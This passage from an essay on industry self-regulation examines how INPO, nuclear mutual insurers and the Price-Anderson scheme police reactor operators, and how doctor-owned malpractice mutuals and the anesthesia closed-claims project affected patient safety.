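Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve had also stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators had made the same mistake with the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, so it was not damaged. The manufacturer and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects the plants, both knew about the incident, but nobody passed a clear warning to the operators at Three Mile Island.

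President Carter appointed a commission to investigate the accident, and it told the industry to set and police its own standards. Utilities had already begun planning a body to do this, and they set up INPO before the end of the year. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) lists INPO's main tasks as raising operating standards, auditing plants and accrediting training programmes. INPO also collects reports of faults and near misses and circulates them to every plant, so that operators know about problems such as stuck valves before they face them.

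The political scientist Joseph Rees took the title of his 1994 history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, from a speech by Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, who told other utility chiefs, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk in the Financial Services and Nuclear Power Industries* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) explains why operators depend on each other in this way. Utilities can make electricity without nuclear power, so the public could decide to abandon it after another accident. Governments consider banks too essential to abandon, which Taylor and Wolak think is one reason banks have not restrained one another in the same way.

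Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the NRC, credits insurance instead, arguing that Three Mile Island made utilities realise that federal law had turned them into one another's insurers. The amounts make this hard to believe. In 1979 an owner owed at most $5 million per reactor after someone else's accident, and Three Mile Island did not cost enough to trigger any charge. A utility with a billion-dollar reactor had much more to fear from a public that wanted it closed. Congress did not raise the maximum charge to $63 million until 1988, nearly nine years after INPO was founded.

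### How INPO puts pressure on a plant

About every two years INPO sends a team of around twenty people to a plant for two weeks. Some are permanent INPO staff and others are operators and engineers on loan from other companies. They watch people work in the control room and on maintenance jobs, interview staff at every level, and compare what they see with INPO's standards. The team's leaders then tell the utility's chief executive what they found, and INPO gives the plant a rating from 1 (best) to 5.

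The borrowed staff know the work well and take ideas back to their own employers. All the utilities pay for INPO jointly, so none can leave the cost to the others. The visits seem thorough. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, describes INPO's process as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" in Camacho (2026), *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*.

INPO cannot fine anyone, but Rees describes a subtler sanction it used at an annual meeting of the industry's chief executives. INPO's president showed them every plant's rating, which stayed within the group. An executive with a bad plant then had to sit among colleagues who knew he was putting their plants at risk too. Most of them had spent their careers in the industry and would meet again the next year.

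This pressure could be strong but slow, as it was at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO criticised Philadelphia Electric's management of the plant for several years, with little result. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO's president then wrote a damning letter, which reached the utility's board and the NRC early in 1988, and the two most senior executives lost their jobs. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, cites this episode from Rees as evidence of INPO's considerable power.

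It is evidence of that, but the executives left only after the government had closed the plant and INPO had broken its usual confidentiality by warning people outside the group. Before then, the badly run company had ignored its peers' criticism for years, and INPO had not stopped operators from sleeping in the control room. INPO probably sped up the executives' departure, and it may have ensured that the board replaced them with better managers.

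### What the insurance adds

The strongest link between INPO and the mutual is NEIL's requirement that its members belong to INPO, which Trout reports from John Gudgel's 2022 dissertation. The dissertation, *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety*, compares nuclear power with environmental pollution and hospital cybersecurity, and concludes that insurance can improve safety at firms that use new technologies. Trout also cites Rees for the claim that peer pressure among executives makes INPO effective.

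A federal rule makes it hard for a utility to give up the INPO membership that NEIL requires. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) worried that a utility might be unable to pay for cleaning up its own site. The NRC now requires $1.06 billion of property insurance at each reactor site, and notes that only NEIL currently sells it. A company that left INPO would therefore lose its NEIL membership and have to convince the NRC that it had equally good protection elsewhere. INPO membership is formally voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs.

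Unlike a shipowner refused by a club, a nuclear operator can't easily find cover elsewhere or move its reactor to a country with laxer rules. Even so, the condition only requires a utility to join INPO and let the inspectors in, so a utility whose plant is rated poorly still meets it. NEIL could threaten to cancel the plant's cover, but that might shut a plant that supplies a million homes, and other members would know they could lose their cover too. The threat is most believable against a company that refuses to cooperate at all.

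There is less evidence on whether ratings affect premiums. Camacho writes that INPO's best practices are a key reference for insurers when they decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. Neither he nor Trout gives a formula for converting an INPO rating into a NEIL premium. The details are clearer for American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), whose engineering score can add a surcharge to a plant's premium. ANI's *Engineering for Safety* describes the pool's inspections as a supplement to those of the NRC and INPO. According to Trout, Gudgel found that ANI's score correlates with both NRC reports and a safety index that INPO normally keeps private.

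This correlation suggests that three sets of inspectors largely agree on which plants are well run. It also suggests that people outside an industry can judge its members, since ANI's engineers work for outsiders and reach similar conclusions. However, most of these engineers probably learned their trade at nuclear plants, so they are outsiders mainly because of who employs them.

ANI's premiums are small compared with the cost of a shutdown. A site with one reactor paid an average premium of about $1.1 million in 2025, while INPO's Jeff Place told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. If ANI doubled a plant's premium, the increase each year would be about a ninth of the cost of one such shutdown. An owner who ignores the cost of shutdowns is therefore unlikely to respond to a higher premium.

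### When every owner pays for one owner's accident

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires nuclear operators to carry insurance for their liability to the public after an accident, and caps that liability. Congress passed it because utilities would not build plants without insurance and insurers would not offer unlimited cover. In 1975 Congress added a compulsory second layer, in which the owners of all large reactors pay when damage from an accident exceeds the insurance on that site.

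ANI's policy, the first layer, provides $500 million per site. In the second layer, each owner can owe up to about $158 million for each of its reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts 95 reactors in the scheme, including a closed one at San Onofre in California, so this layer can provide about $15 billion. A court can add a surcharge of up to 5 percent, or about $7.9 million per reactor. With the surcharge, the two layers total roughly $16.3 billion. If that is not enough, Congress has committed to consider further relief but has not promised to pay.

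If an accident did $5 billion of damage to the public, ANI would pay the first $500 million. Reactor owners would pay the remaining $4.5 billion, about $47 million for each of the 95 reactors. A utility with a single reactor in another state would owe $47 million, and a company with twenty would owe nearly $950 million. The owner of the damaged reactor would owe the same $47 million for it.

Reactor owners have promised the $15 billion but have not paid it into a fund. The master policy for this layer is reproduced in *§ 140.109 Appendix I* of the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. It limits coverage to the money the insurers actually receive from the owners, plus whatever they have agreed to advance if an owner fails to pay. The American Nuclear Society explains that owners pay in annual instalments. A yearly maximum of about $25 million per reactor would spread the full charge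 over more than six years. No owner has yet had to pay, because no accident has exhausted a first layer.

The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes the second layer as industry self-insurance. It works like a mutual in which the law sets members' payments and nobody may leave. Shared residual liability, a proposal for AI developers, resembles it. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) objects that pooling everyone's risk under a cap gives an operator no reason to consider the financial cost of dangers specific to its own plant. A reactor owes the same after an accident whether it is beside a large city or in a desert, and however well it is run.

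The objection goes too far as a claim about operators' incentives overall, because an owner whose reactor is wrecked loses it, and ANI can charge a bad plant more for the first layer. But the objection is right about the second layer. Equal charges give each owner a reason to worry about the others, but the owner that caused an accident bears almost none of the public's losses, so the other owners have to supply the discipline that pricing doesn't.

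The cap also leaves most of the damage from a large accident uncovered. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at 21.5 trillion yen, about $190 billion at the time. Part of that was for dismantling the plant, which Price-Anderson does not cover, but compensation and decontamination alone came to several times the American limit. Damage beyond $16 billion does not add to what an operator would pay for another operator's accident, much as a shipowner pays nothing more once the club's members have paid their maximum, but the cap does not limit what the operator could lose if the accident threatened the industry's survival.

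### How much of the safety record is due to peers

A nuclear plant is cheap to run once built, so its owner normally runs it whenever possible. Its capacity factor, the share of its maximum possible output that it produces, is therefore a fair measure of how often things go wrong. Taylor and Wolak report that the average capacity factor for American plants rose from under 50 percent in the early 1970s to almost 91 percent in 2010. INPO's own statistics show that the typical plant had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and has had close to none in most years since about 2000.

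Claims Journal reports that utility officials credit INPO with the rise in output, and Taylor and Wolak call INPO a major factor in the gains in both safety and reliability. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effect in 1998. According to Camacho's summary of their results, INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output, even where it had acted for safety reasons.

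Other things changed over the same years. The NRC ordered expensive changes to equipment, training and control rooms after 1979 and stationed its own inspectors permanently at every plant. Manufacturers and utilities learned from experience. From the late 1990s many states let power companies compete, and a few large companies bought up plants that small utilities had struggled to run. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, associate deregulation and consolidation with a 10 percent increase in operating performance.

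These causes are hard to separate because every American utility joined INPO at about the same time, leaving no group of similar plants that had the NRC's inspectors but not INPO's. Premium data do not settle the matter either. Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk*, relates insurance premiums to measures of nuclear safety, but the two could be linked because insurers make plants safer, because insurers charge safe plants less, or both.

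There is better evidence that insurers understood the risk. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. The government's main study, from 1975, had estimated once in 20,000 years. A later analysis of actual incidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer. Insurers had reason to be pessimistic because their own money was at stake. However, the 1981 study examined how they priced accidents, so it provides little evidence of how many they prevented.

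Reliability is also an easy test of peer monitoring, because a plant that rarely breaks down makes more money. Place says that members' costs fall as they improve. A well-managed utility would welcome INPO's advice to maintain its pumps properly, so its peers need only overcome ignorance or inertia. Their task is harder when a company expects to gain by delaying a safety measure.

### What inspectors missed at Davis-Besse

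That test came at Davis-Besse, the plant in Ohio where the valve had stuck open in 1977. In 2001 inspectors found cracks at other plants in the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC asked operators of similar reactors to check for cracks by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, did not want to close the plant early for an inspection and argued that it could wait until the spring refuelling. NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant down but accepted a compromise that let it run until mid-February 2002.

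In March, workers found that acid leaking from a cracked tube had eaten a hole the size of a football through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about a third of an inch thick held back the reactor's water, which was at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. If the lining had burst, the plant would have had to rely on its emergency cooling to prevent a meltdown.

The hole had probably been growing for years. Signs outside the lid included rust that clogged air filters so fast that workers had to keep replacing them, and dried acid that they could not clean off. INPO's teams normally visited about every two years, so they must have been at the plant while some of these signs were present. The NRC had inspectors there every day. Its inspector general later found that concern about the cost to FirstEnergy had strongly influenced the decision to let the reactor keep running.

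The regulator therefore failed as much as the peers did. In one respect the failure counts more against peer monitoring, because fellow engineers should be good at noticing this kind of problem. Operators had known for years that leaking acid could corrode a reactor's steel. INPO sent every plant a detailed account of the incident afterwards, as it was set up to do, but the other owners had just come close, without knowing it, to an accident that could have closed their plants.

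FirstEnergy kept the plant closed for two years. It paid a record NRC fine of $5.45 million, and in 2006 it agreed to pay another $28 million after admitting that employees had misled the regulator. It also filed a claim with NEIL for the damage, supported by a consultants' report which concluded that most of the corrosion had happened in the last weeks before the shutdown. The company had earlier told the NRC that the corrosion was much slower and that its own staff had missed the warning signs for years. In 2007 the NRC demanded that FirstEnergy explain the difference.

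A member that wants its mutual to pay a claim has a reason to present its conduct in the best light. INPO's separation from NEIL helps because a worker can describe a mistake to an INPO team without directly telling the people who will decide whether to pay the company's next claim.

### Members against their own insurer

The largest claim in NEIL's history came from the Crystal River plant in Florida and had nothing to do with radiation. In 2009 the owner, Progress Energy, cut a hole in the concrete building around the reactor to replace two large pieces of equipment, and the concrete wall split internally. In 2011, when the repairs were nearly finished, the wall split again in another place.

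NEIL paid $305 million and then questioned how much more it owed. The policy's limit applied to each accident, so the amount depended on whether the second split was a new accident or part of the first, and on whether the policy covered it at all. Duke Energy inherited the dispute when it took over Progress in 2012. In early 2013, the two sides reached a mediated settlement under which NEIL paid another $530 million, for a total of $835 million. Duke closed the plant permanently because repairs might have cost more than $3 billion.

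In 2012, new steam generators at the San Onofre plant in California turned out to be wearing out much too fast, and its owners closed both working reactors the next year. NEIL settled their claims for $400 million in 2015. The two settlements cost NEIL more than $1.2 billion, a large sum for an insurer with total assets of $5.32 billion, according to Weiss Ratings' *Nuclear Electric Ins Ltd*.

NEIL's resistance in the Crystal River dispute suggests that it was guarding the other members' money, though one could also read the dispute as a failure of mutuality, because a company that had paid premiums for years had to fight an insurer it partly owned. The record on prevention is worse, because neither NEIL's specialists nor INPO's teams stopped the wall from splitting during a planned engineering project that the owner managed itself. They might reasonably have failed to foresee the first split,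 which surprised almost everyone, but the second is harder to excuse.

Much of the remaining loss fell on Duke's Florida customers, who had no say in the matter. In 2016 Duke issued bonds to recover about $1.3 billion of the plant's costs, and these customers are repaying them through their electricity bills. A utility that can pass losses on to its customers has less to fear from an accident than the size of the loss would suggest, whether or not it belongs to a mutual.

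### Keeping the reports secret

INPO's ratings and inspection reports are not public. NRC staff may read the reports at a plant, but they generally avoid taking copies because the public could then request them under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act covers records held by the government but not those held by INPO, which is a private body.

In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group founded by Ralph Nader, asked the NRC for some INPO documents that it did hold, the reports on faults and incidents that INPO circulated among plants. INPO had given the NRC copies on condition that it did not publish them. The NRC refused, citing a legal exemption for confidential commercial information, and the case went through the courts for eight years.

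INPO argued that engineers will describe their mistakes fully if the reports stay confidential and go to people who want to prevent the same mistakes elsewhere. If a report might appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit, the engineer will say less and the company's lawyers will edit what remains. Other plants would then learn less, and the NRC would too, because INPO would stop sending it the reports. On this view, publishing the reports would make the public less safe and, before long, no better informed.

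Under a test from a 1974 case, courts at the time treated commercial information as confidential if disclosure would probably make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future, or would substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington kept this test for information that companies must hand over but created an easier one for information they provide voluntarily, which is confidential if the supplier would not customarily release it to the public. INPO's reports met the easier test, so the NRC could withhold them.

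The campaigners pointed out that the NRC could have ordered the industry to hand over the reports, in which case the stricter test would have applied. The majority replied that the law does not oblige an agency to use its powers in whatever way makes the most information public. A company that never publishes anything could easily meet the new test. Four of the eleven judges dissented, including Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who thought the test left too much to the habits of the companies that supplied the information.

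The Supreme Court went further in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), in which a newspaper sought the amounts that individual shops received from the government's food-stamp programme. The Court dropped the requirement to show substantial competitive harm. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary. The difference between voluntary and compulsory reports, which decided the INPO case, now matters much less.

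A 2016 amendment, however, lets an agency withhold a record only if the agency reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. In 2022, a federal appeals court in New York applied this to commercial information and took the relevant interest to be the supplier's commercial or financial interests. An industry that wanted to keep safety reports secret today might therefore have to explain what harm their release would do, though it could probably cite the same loss of candour.

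The candour argument is strongest for first-hand accounts of mistakes, where the details matter and the speaker has something to lose. Even there, the law already requires plants to report many incidents to the NRC, which publishes them, and plants have not stopped reporting. The reports that INPO gathers may be franker, but only people with access to both can compare them. In 1993 Public Citizen, the parent organisation of the campaign group, compared leaked INPO evaluations with the NRC's public assessments of the same plants and reported that the NRC's assessments left out most of the problems INPO had found. This supports INPO's claim to see more than the regulator, but it also means that people who lived near those plants did not know about problems the industry had found.

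The argument for confidentiality is weaker for the ratings, because a single number from 1 to 5 does not reveal who admitted what. Publishing it would show neighbours, investors and state officials which plants worried the industry's own experts, and would add to the pressure that executives already feel from one another. Publication would probably also make companies fight harder over their ratings and make inspectors hesitate to give bad ones. Still, the Peach Bottom case suggests it can be worthwhile, since INPO's criticism had its greatest effect once it reached people outside the group.

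### The conditions that helped

Nuclear utilities had unusually little to gain from keeping secrets from one another or from cutting corners to get ahead. For most of INPO's early years, each sold electricity in its own territory at prices a regulator approved, so a utility that found a better way to maintain a pump lost no customers by sharing it. Taylor and Wolak add that regulated revenue limited how much an owner could earn by taking extra risks, and they worry that competition has since weakened this protection.

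So far the worry has not come true. About half of American reactors came to sell their power in competitive markets, and *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety at plants that changed hands did not get worse and may have improved. But these companies compete only in a narrow sense. They sell an identical product from plants they already own, and none gains a lead by being the first to run a new kind of reactor.

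They also use similar reactors. Every commercial power reactor now operating in the United States is cooled by ordinary water and belongs to one of two basic types, so an engineer from one plant can understand another quickly. A fault found in one reactor often points to a risk in many others. The designs change slowly, so a lesson from ten years ago is usually still useful.

The NRC could shut a plant when peer pressure failed, as it did at Peach Bottom. It also gives INPO some authority of its own, notably by relying on INPO's accreditation of training programmes. Trout, drawing on work by Neil Gunningham and Rees, attributes the success of self-regulation partly to the constant threat of government action, along with peer pressure and an industry-wide dependence on fragile public trust.

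These conditions are now changing. Nuclear News' *NRC news* (2026) reports that an executive order of May 2025 requires the NRC to overhaul its rules within eighteen months. The agency also plans fewer inspections, which Nieh has justified partly by citing the strength of the industry's safety culture. The danger is that the NRC will treat INPO as a replacement for its own inspections, which helped make INPO effective.

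New companies want to build reactors of unfamiliar designs. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join as early as 2026. An adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework because the NRC had not settled how it would oversee very small reactors. This caution has some basis, since INPO built its methods around large conventional plants and most of these companies do not yet run a reactor. But several of them come from Silicon Valley, and their safety culture differs from that of utilities that were running reactors at the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

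They may also have less reason to fear one another's mistakes. The second layer of Price-Anderson applies only to reactors of 100 megawatts or more, so the owner of a single very small reactor would owe nothing after somebody else's accident. But an accident at that small reactor could still turn the public against large ones too.

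## Doctors' mutual malpractice insurers

In the mid-1970s, American doctors founded dozens of insurers to cover one another against malpractice claims, after commercial insurers raised their prices sharply or stopped selling cover. Doctors on these insurers' committees judged their colleagues' work and sometimes penalised or dropped them. But a doctor may share an insurer with several thousand strangers, and a single mistake by one of them costs each of the others almost nothing. The best-known safety improvement connected with malpractice insurance, in anesthesia, resulted more from the information in insurers' files than from who owned the insurers.

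### The crisis of the 1970s

Malpractice insurance pays when a patient sues a doctor for careless treatment. *Trends in Medical Malpractice Insurance, 1970-1985* (Posner 1986) quotes a survey that found the price of a fixed amount of cover rose sevenfold for physicians and tenfold for surgeons between 1960 and 1972. In the mid-1970s premiums rose again, by up to 500 percent in some states, and major insurers left other states. In May 1975 anesthesiologists in northern California protested by doing only emergency work.

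Patients were suing more often and winning more money. Insurers had delayed raising prices, and a stock market fall had reduced their capital and investment income. *Obstetrical Malpractice Insurance*, a chapter by an Institute of Medicine committee (National Academies Press), adds that many states refused the increases insurers wanted and stopped them from switching to "claims-made" policies. The older "occurrence" policies covered any mistake made during the policy year, even if the patient sued a decade later, so insurers had to guess what future juries would award. A claims-made policy covers only claims made while it is in force.

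State medical societies and other groups of doctors set up nearly forty insurers between 1975 and 1982, usually as mutuals or reciprocals, a similar form in which policyholders insure one another through a manager. Commercial insurers called them "bedpan mutuals", according to Rough Notes. By the mid-1980s, companies sponsored by doctors and hospitals were collecting more than half of the country's malpractice premiums. Posner, who worked for the insurance broker Marsh & McLennan, writes that many founders believed they could do the job better than commercial insurers, partly because people who knew the work could help prevent injuries.

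At least eleven states tried a different remedy, the patient compensation fund. A doctor bought perhaps the first $100,000 of cover from an insurer, and the fund paid the part of any award above that. The fund raised money through a surcharge on premiums, and some funds could bill every participating doctor and hospital afterwards, much like a mutual making a call. Posner found that very few of these funds, if any, tried to identify dangerous doctors or prevent injuries. Florida's fund collapsed and ended up in court with its own hospitals and doctors over more than $100 million in disputed bills. Sharing losses therefore does not by itself lead to policing, and members may refuse to pay a call.

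### How doctors judged one another

An applicant to a doctors' mutual had to describe their training, past claims and the procedures they performed, and a committee of practising doctors reviewed doubtful applications. When a patient sued a member, doctors in the same specialty read the medical records and advised the mutual whether to fight or settle. If they thought the care was poor, the mutual could add a surcharge, stop covering certain operations, require a colleague to supervise the doctor, or refuse to renew the policy. Many hospitals would not let an uninsured doctor treat patients, so losing cover could end a doctor's career.

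*The Role of Physician-Owned Insurance Companies in the Detection and Deterrence of Negligence*, by William Schwartz and Daniel Mendelson (Journal of the American Medical Association, 1989), examined how often the companies used these powers. It relied on the companies' own reports of their decisions in the mid-1980s. In a year, the companies dropped fewer than 1 in 100 of their doctors for negligent practice and imposed a lesser penalty on roughly 2 in 100 more. State licensing boards were revoking far fewer licences. On this evidence, doctors were more willing to act against a colleague through an insurer than states were through their boards.

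The study does not show whether patients were any safer, because it counted penalties rather than injuries and did not follow similar doctors whose insurers had outside owners. Some of the doctors who lost cover may have been unlucky rather than careless. According to a companion paper, many of the doctors who lost cover found it again with surplus-lines insurers, which accept risks that ordinary insurers refuse and charge much more. Refusing a bad doctor therefore protected the other members but not necessarily the public, as when a P&I club turns away a ship.

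A few companies went further and told their members how to practise. The Utah Medical Insurance Association expected its doctors to follow a manual of obstetric protocols, including rules on breech births, the use of forceps and when to refer a patient. Practising doctors and university faculty wrote it from professional guidelines and the company's own claims. Colorado's doctor-owned insurer required an ultrasound scan on a set schedule near the end of pregnancy.

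Other insurers refused to set any standards. According to the National Academies Press chapter, some thought doctors should run their own practices. They also feared that any recommendation would become a legal standard, which a patient's lawyer could use against a doctor who had not followed it. This is close to Trout's point that an insurer may have little reason to raise an industry's usual standard. The committee was impressed by the number of injury-prevention schemes but found too little data to judge whether any worked.

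### What a colleague's mistake costs

Suppose a patient wins $1 million from a doctor whose mutual has 5,000 members. Posner reports that doctors' companies typically kept between $200,000 and $500,000 of a claim and reinsured the rest. If this one kept $500,000, the claim would cost each member $100. No surgeon would spend an afternoon reading a stranger's records for the chance of saving $100. The reviews happened because the company organised them for everybody, and because carelessness across the whole membership would have been expensive.

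A doctor who made a mistake often paid little more than the insurer's other members. Danzon's *Liability and Liability Insurance for Medical Malpractice* (1985) notes that doctors usually carry almost complete cover. This is puzzling, because an insurer worried about moral hazard should leave part of each loss with the customer. Her explanation is that courts sometimes blame careful doctors, so even careful doctors want insurance and a good legal defence. If the doctor paid part of the award, the insurer would save less by winning, so it would spend less on lawyers. Making doctors bear more of their losses might therefore make them more careful, but it would also leave them less well defended.

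Attempts at experience rating were mostly disappointing. The St. Paul company, a large commercial insurer, tried it in Georgia and gave up. Closed claims were too old to show much about how a doctor currently practised, and charging a doctor for an open claim was unfair because the doctor might still win. New York passed a law in 1985 requiring a merit rating plan, but its insurance department was not satisfied with the results. Doctors in high-risk specialties opposed the plan, and the claims were hard to interpret.

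Most harm from negligence also never leads to a claim. The Cato Institute's *Reforming Medical Malpractice Insurance* cites evidence that only about 10 percent of cases involving negligence do. A careless doctor can go years without a claim, while a careful obstetrician can be sued twice. As with rare disasters, the insurer therefore has to look at how its members work.

Danzon argued elsewhere that the main advantage of doctors' mutuals is probably that their members have the incentive and the knowledge to use claims to reduce risk. Losses were spread so thinly that the knowledge was probably worth more than the incentive. A commercial insurer can hire doctors to supply some of that knowledge, as American Nuclear Insurers hires engineers.

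### The anesthesia claim files

OpenAnesthesia reports that in the early 1980s anesthesiologists were about 3 percent of insured doctors but accounted for 11 percent of the money paid in claims. Their premiums were correspondingly high, at about $41,000 a year in 2015 dollars according to *The Anesthesia Closed Claims Project*, a set of slides on the project's history. In 1982 ABC broadcast a documentary about patients who had died or suffered brain damage under anesthesia, which made the specialty's problem public.

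Serious accidents were too rare for any one hospital to learn much from its own, and nobody else had good records of them. *The Malpractice Controversy and the Quality of Patient Care*, written during the 1970s crisis, criticized the lack of any agency responsible for gathering malpractice insurance data centrally. But each insurer's closed files, on claims that had been dropped, settled or decided, contained medical records, witnesses' statements and expert opinions about what had gone wrong.

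The American Society of Anesthesiologists asked insurers to open these files. *Closed Claims Study Seeks Data* (1986), an article from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, describes how the project worked. Practising anesthesiologists read each file at the insurer and extracted the clinical details, and a central team combined the results in a database without names. Doctors owned most of the insurers, but the commercial St. Paul company also took part, so this kind of sharing did not require a mutual.

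*Adverse respiratory events in anesthesia* analysed 1,541 claims and found that breathing problems caused about a third of the injuries. In 85 percent of those cases the patient died or suffered brain damage. Sometimes the doctor had put the breathing tube into the oesophagus, which leads to the stomach, instead of the windpipe. In many of these cases the doctor had listened to the chest to check the tube's position and wrongly concluded that it was in the right place.

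Two devices could catch such mistakes. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates the oxygen in the blood. A capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the breath and reads almost zero if the tube is in the oesophagus. The reviewers judged that better monitoring would have prevented most of the breathing injuries, but only 36 percent of those in which the doctor had struggled to insert the tube. The society required pulse oximeters from 1990 and, from 1991, a carbon dioxide test to check the tube's position.

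The project may not deserve all the credit for the fall in anesthesia deaths and insurance premiums that followed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI systems, says the project turned pooled claims into practices that helped to reduce deaths sharply and made insurance easier to get. A commonly quoted figure comes from the Institute of Medicine's 1999 report *To Err Is Human*, which said that deaths from anesthesia had fallen from about 2 in 10,000 operations in the early 1980s to about 1 in 200,000 or 300,000. By the mid-2000s the average premium was around $20,000, at least a third lower than in the 1980s after inflation.

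The fall in deaths was probably smaller than this. Robert Lagasse, an anesthesiologist, pointed out in 2002 that studies had defined an anesthesia death in different ways, and his own review of hospital records found a death rate of about 1 in 13,000. The claims files cannot show how far the death rate fell, because they do not count the operations that went well. But the claims did become less serious. According to the project's slides, death or permanent brain damage made up 55 to 60 percent of claims in the 1970s and about 40 percent later.

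The timing also makes it hard to give the pooled files most of the credit. The society adopted its first monitoring standards in October 1986, before the project had published much, and modelled them on rules that Harvard's teaching hospitals had introduced the year before. Claims from those hospitals' group captive had helped to persuade their anesthesiologists that they needed common rules. So an insurer owned by its members played a part in the standards, but it was a small Boston insurer that knew its hospitals well, not the national pool of files.

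The devices may have mattered less than the reviewers expected. In 2006, Frederick Cheney, who had led the project, and his colleagues returned to the files and found that the share of claims for death and brain damage had been falling since 1975, well before the devices were common, and that the decline seemed unrelated to their spread. Breathing problems did cause a smaller share of the severe injuries once doctors had them, as one would expect if the devices worked. In a Danish trial with 20,802 patients, pulse oximeters revealed many more episodes of low oxygen but did not significantly reduce complications or deaths. Deaths were so rare that even a trial of that size could easily have missed a real benefit.

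Better drugs, better training and more specialists in intensive care also contributed to the improvement in anesthesia, and anesthesiologists had taken up safety as a cause after the bad publicity. Mutual ownership explains very little of the improvement. The same doctors' companies insured obstetricians, whose average premiums rose by 171 percent between 1982 and 1986. If membership of a mutual had been the main reason anesthesia improved, other specialties should have improved similarly.

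The project's most defensible contribution is that it showed the profession which accidents to worry about and gave the devices' supporters evidence that colleagues found hard to dismiss. But injuries took five years on average to reach the database, APSF (2001) reports, and minor ones often never did. That delay was tolerable in anesthesia because the causes of patient deaths change slowly.

### PIE Mutual and the price of cover

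The Physicians Insurance Exchange, or PIE Mutual, Ohio's largest malpractice insurer, failed even though members of a mutual own it and depend on it, and so ought to care whether it can pay its claims. James Lang, an insurance executive, said that PIE once covered about 55 percent of the state's doctors (in Alcorn, *1 view*). Its profits until 1988 attracted competitors, which cut their premiums. PIE then cut its own to keep its members, just as claims were becoming larger and more frequent.

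Ohio asked a court for control of PIE in December 1997, and the court ordered its liquidation three months later, according to an appeal decision on Leagle. Insurance Journal (2000) reports that PIE owed about $275 million more than it had. More than 28,000 claims against its doctors were outstanding and could have totaled $800 million. The liquidators sued former executives and directors. PIE's law firm and its accountants, KPMG, agreed to pay a combined $18.75 million without admitting fault.

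Injured patients, as well as doctors, suffered from PIE's failure. Cleveland Scene reported on a man who lost a hand and sued over delayed care. PIE should have paid $1 million of his award. He settled early in the liquidation, but more than a decade later the state still owed him $545,000.

Doctors can see this year's premium, but most of the claims it has to cover will arrive years later. Doctors who own their insurer are also its customers, so they welcome low premiums, particularly if they plan to retire or change insurers before the claims come in. P&I clubs address this problem by billing departing shipowners for the years when they were members. Many doctors' companies instead sold policies that did not allow calls for extra premiums, which made the policies easier to sell. Any shortfall then had to come out of the company's reserves. Once those ran out, it fell on patients, the doctors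 they had sued, or state guarantee funds with low limits.

PIE was not typical. *Influences of Organizational Form on Medical Malpractice Insurer Operations* (Lei and Schmit, 2008) compared how much different insurers set aside for future claims. Doctor-directed insurers were less likely than others to set aside too little, and when they did, the shortfall was smaller. Lei and Schmit think these insurers are more cautious and better informed. Because the study compared accounts rather than injuries, it is evidence that doctors can judge one another's risks, but not that they reduce those risks.

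They also found that fast-growing insurers took more risks with their reserves, and the doctors' companies that failed fit this pattern. MIIX, in New Jersey, started with about $23 million in interest-free loans from local doctors. In the 1990s a new president persuaded its board that it had to expand into other states (Medical Economics, *How malpractice insurer grew too big too fast*). It stopped writing new policies in 2002. Doctors in New Jersey had known a good deal about their neighbours but presumably knew much less about doctors in Texas.

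Other insurers underpriced malpractice cover too. Kolodkin (2001) reports that malpractice insurers as a whole were on course to pay out $1.40 for every dollar of premium in 2000. St. Paul left the business the following year. The Congressional Research Service's *Medical Malpractice Insurance* notes that the problems of the 1970s recurred in the 1980s and again in the early 2000s. Doctor-owned companies had made sure that cover was available, but its price still changed sharply.

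### Competitors, patients and the public

Nurse-midwives can deliver babies for less than obstetricians charge, but they usually need a doctor who will take over if something goes wrong. Some insurers added a surcharge to the premiums of obstetricians who worked with midwives, arguing that a patient who sued the midwife would probably sue the doctor too. The midwives replied that only 6 percent of them had ever been sued. According to the National Academies Press chapter, the dispute could not be settled because the claims data were not generally available. The chapter also reports that doctors' groups had previously discouraged such partnerships, partly by restricting access to insurance.

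In one case, the Federal Trade Commission challenged State Volunteer Mutual, a doctor-owned insurer in Tennessee, for cancelling the insurance of an obstetrician who had agreed to back up two independent midwives. The doctors who would lose business to the midwives were among the insurer's owners. In 1983 the company accepted an order restricting such refusals of coverage. Insurers need to be able to turn away dangerous doctors, but outsiders cannot easily tell that kind of refusal from one meant to keep out a competitor.

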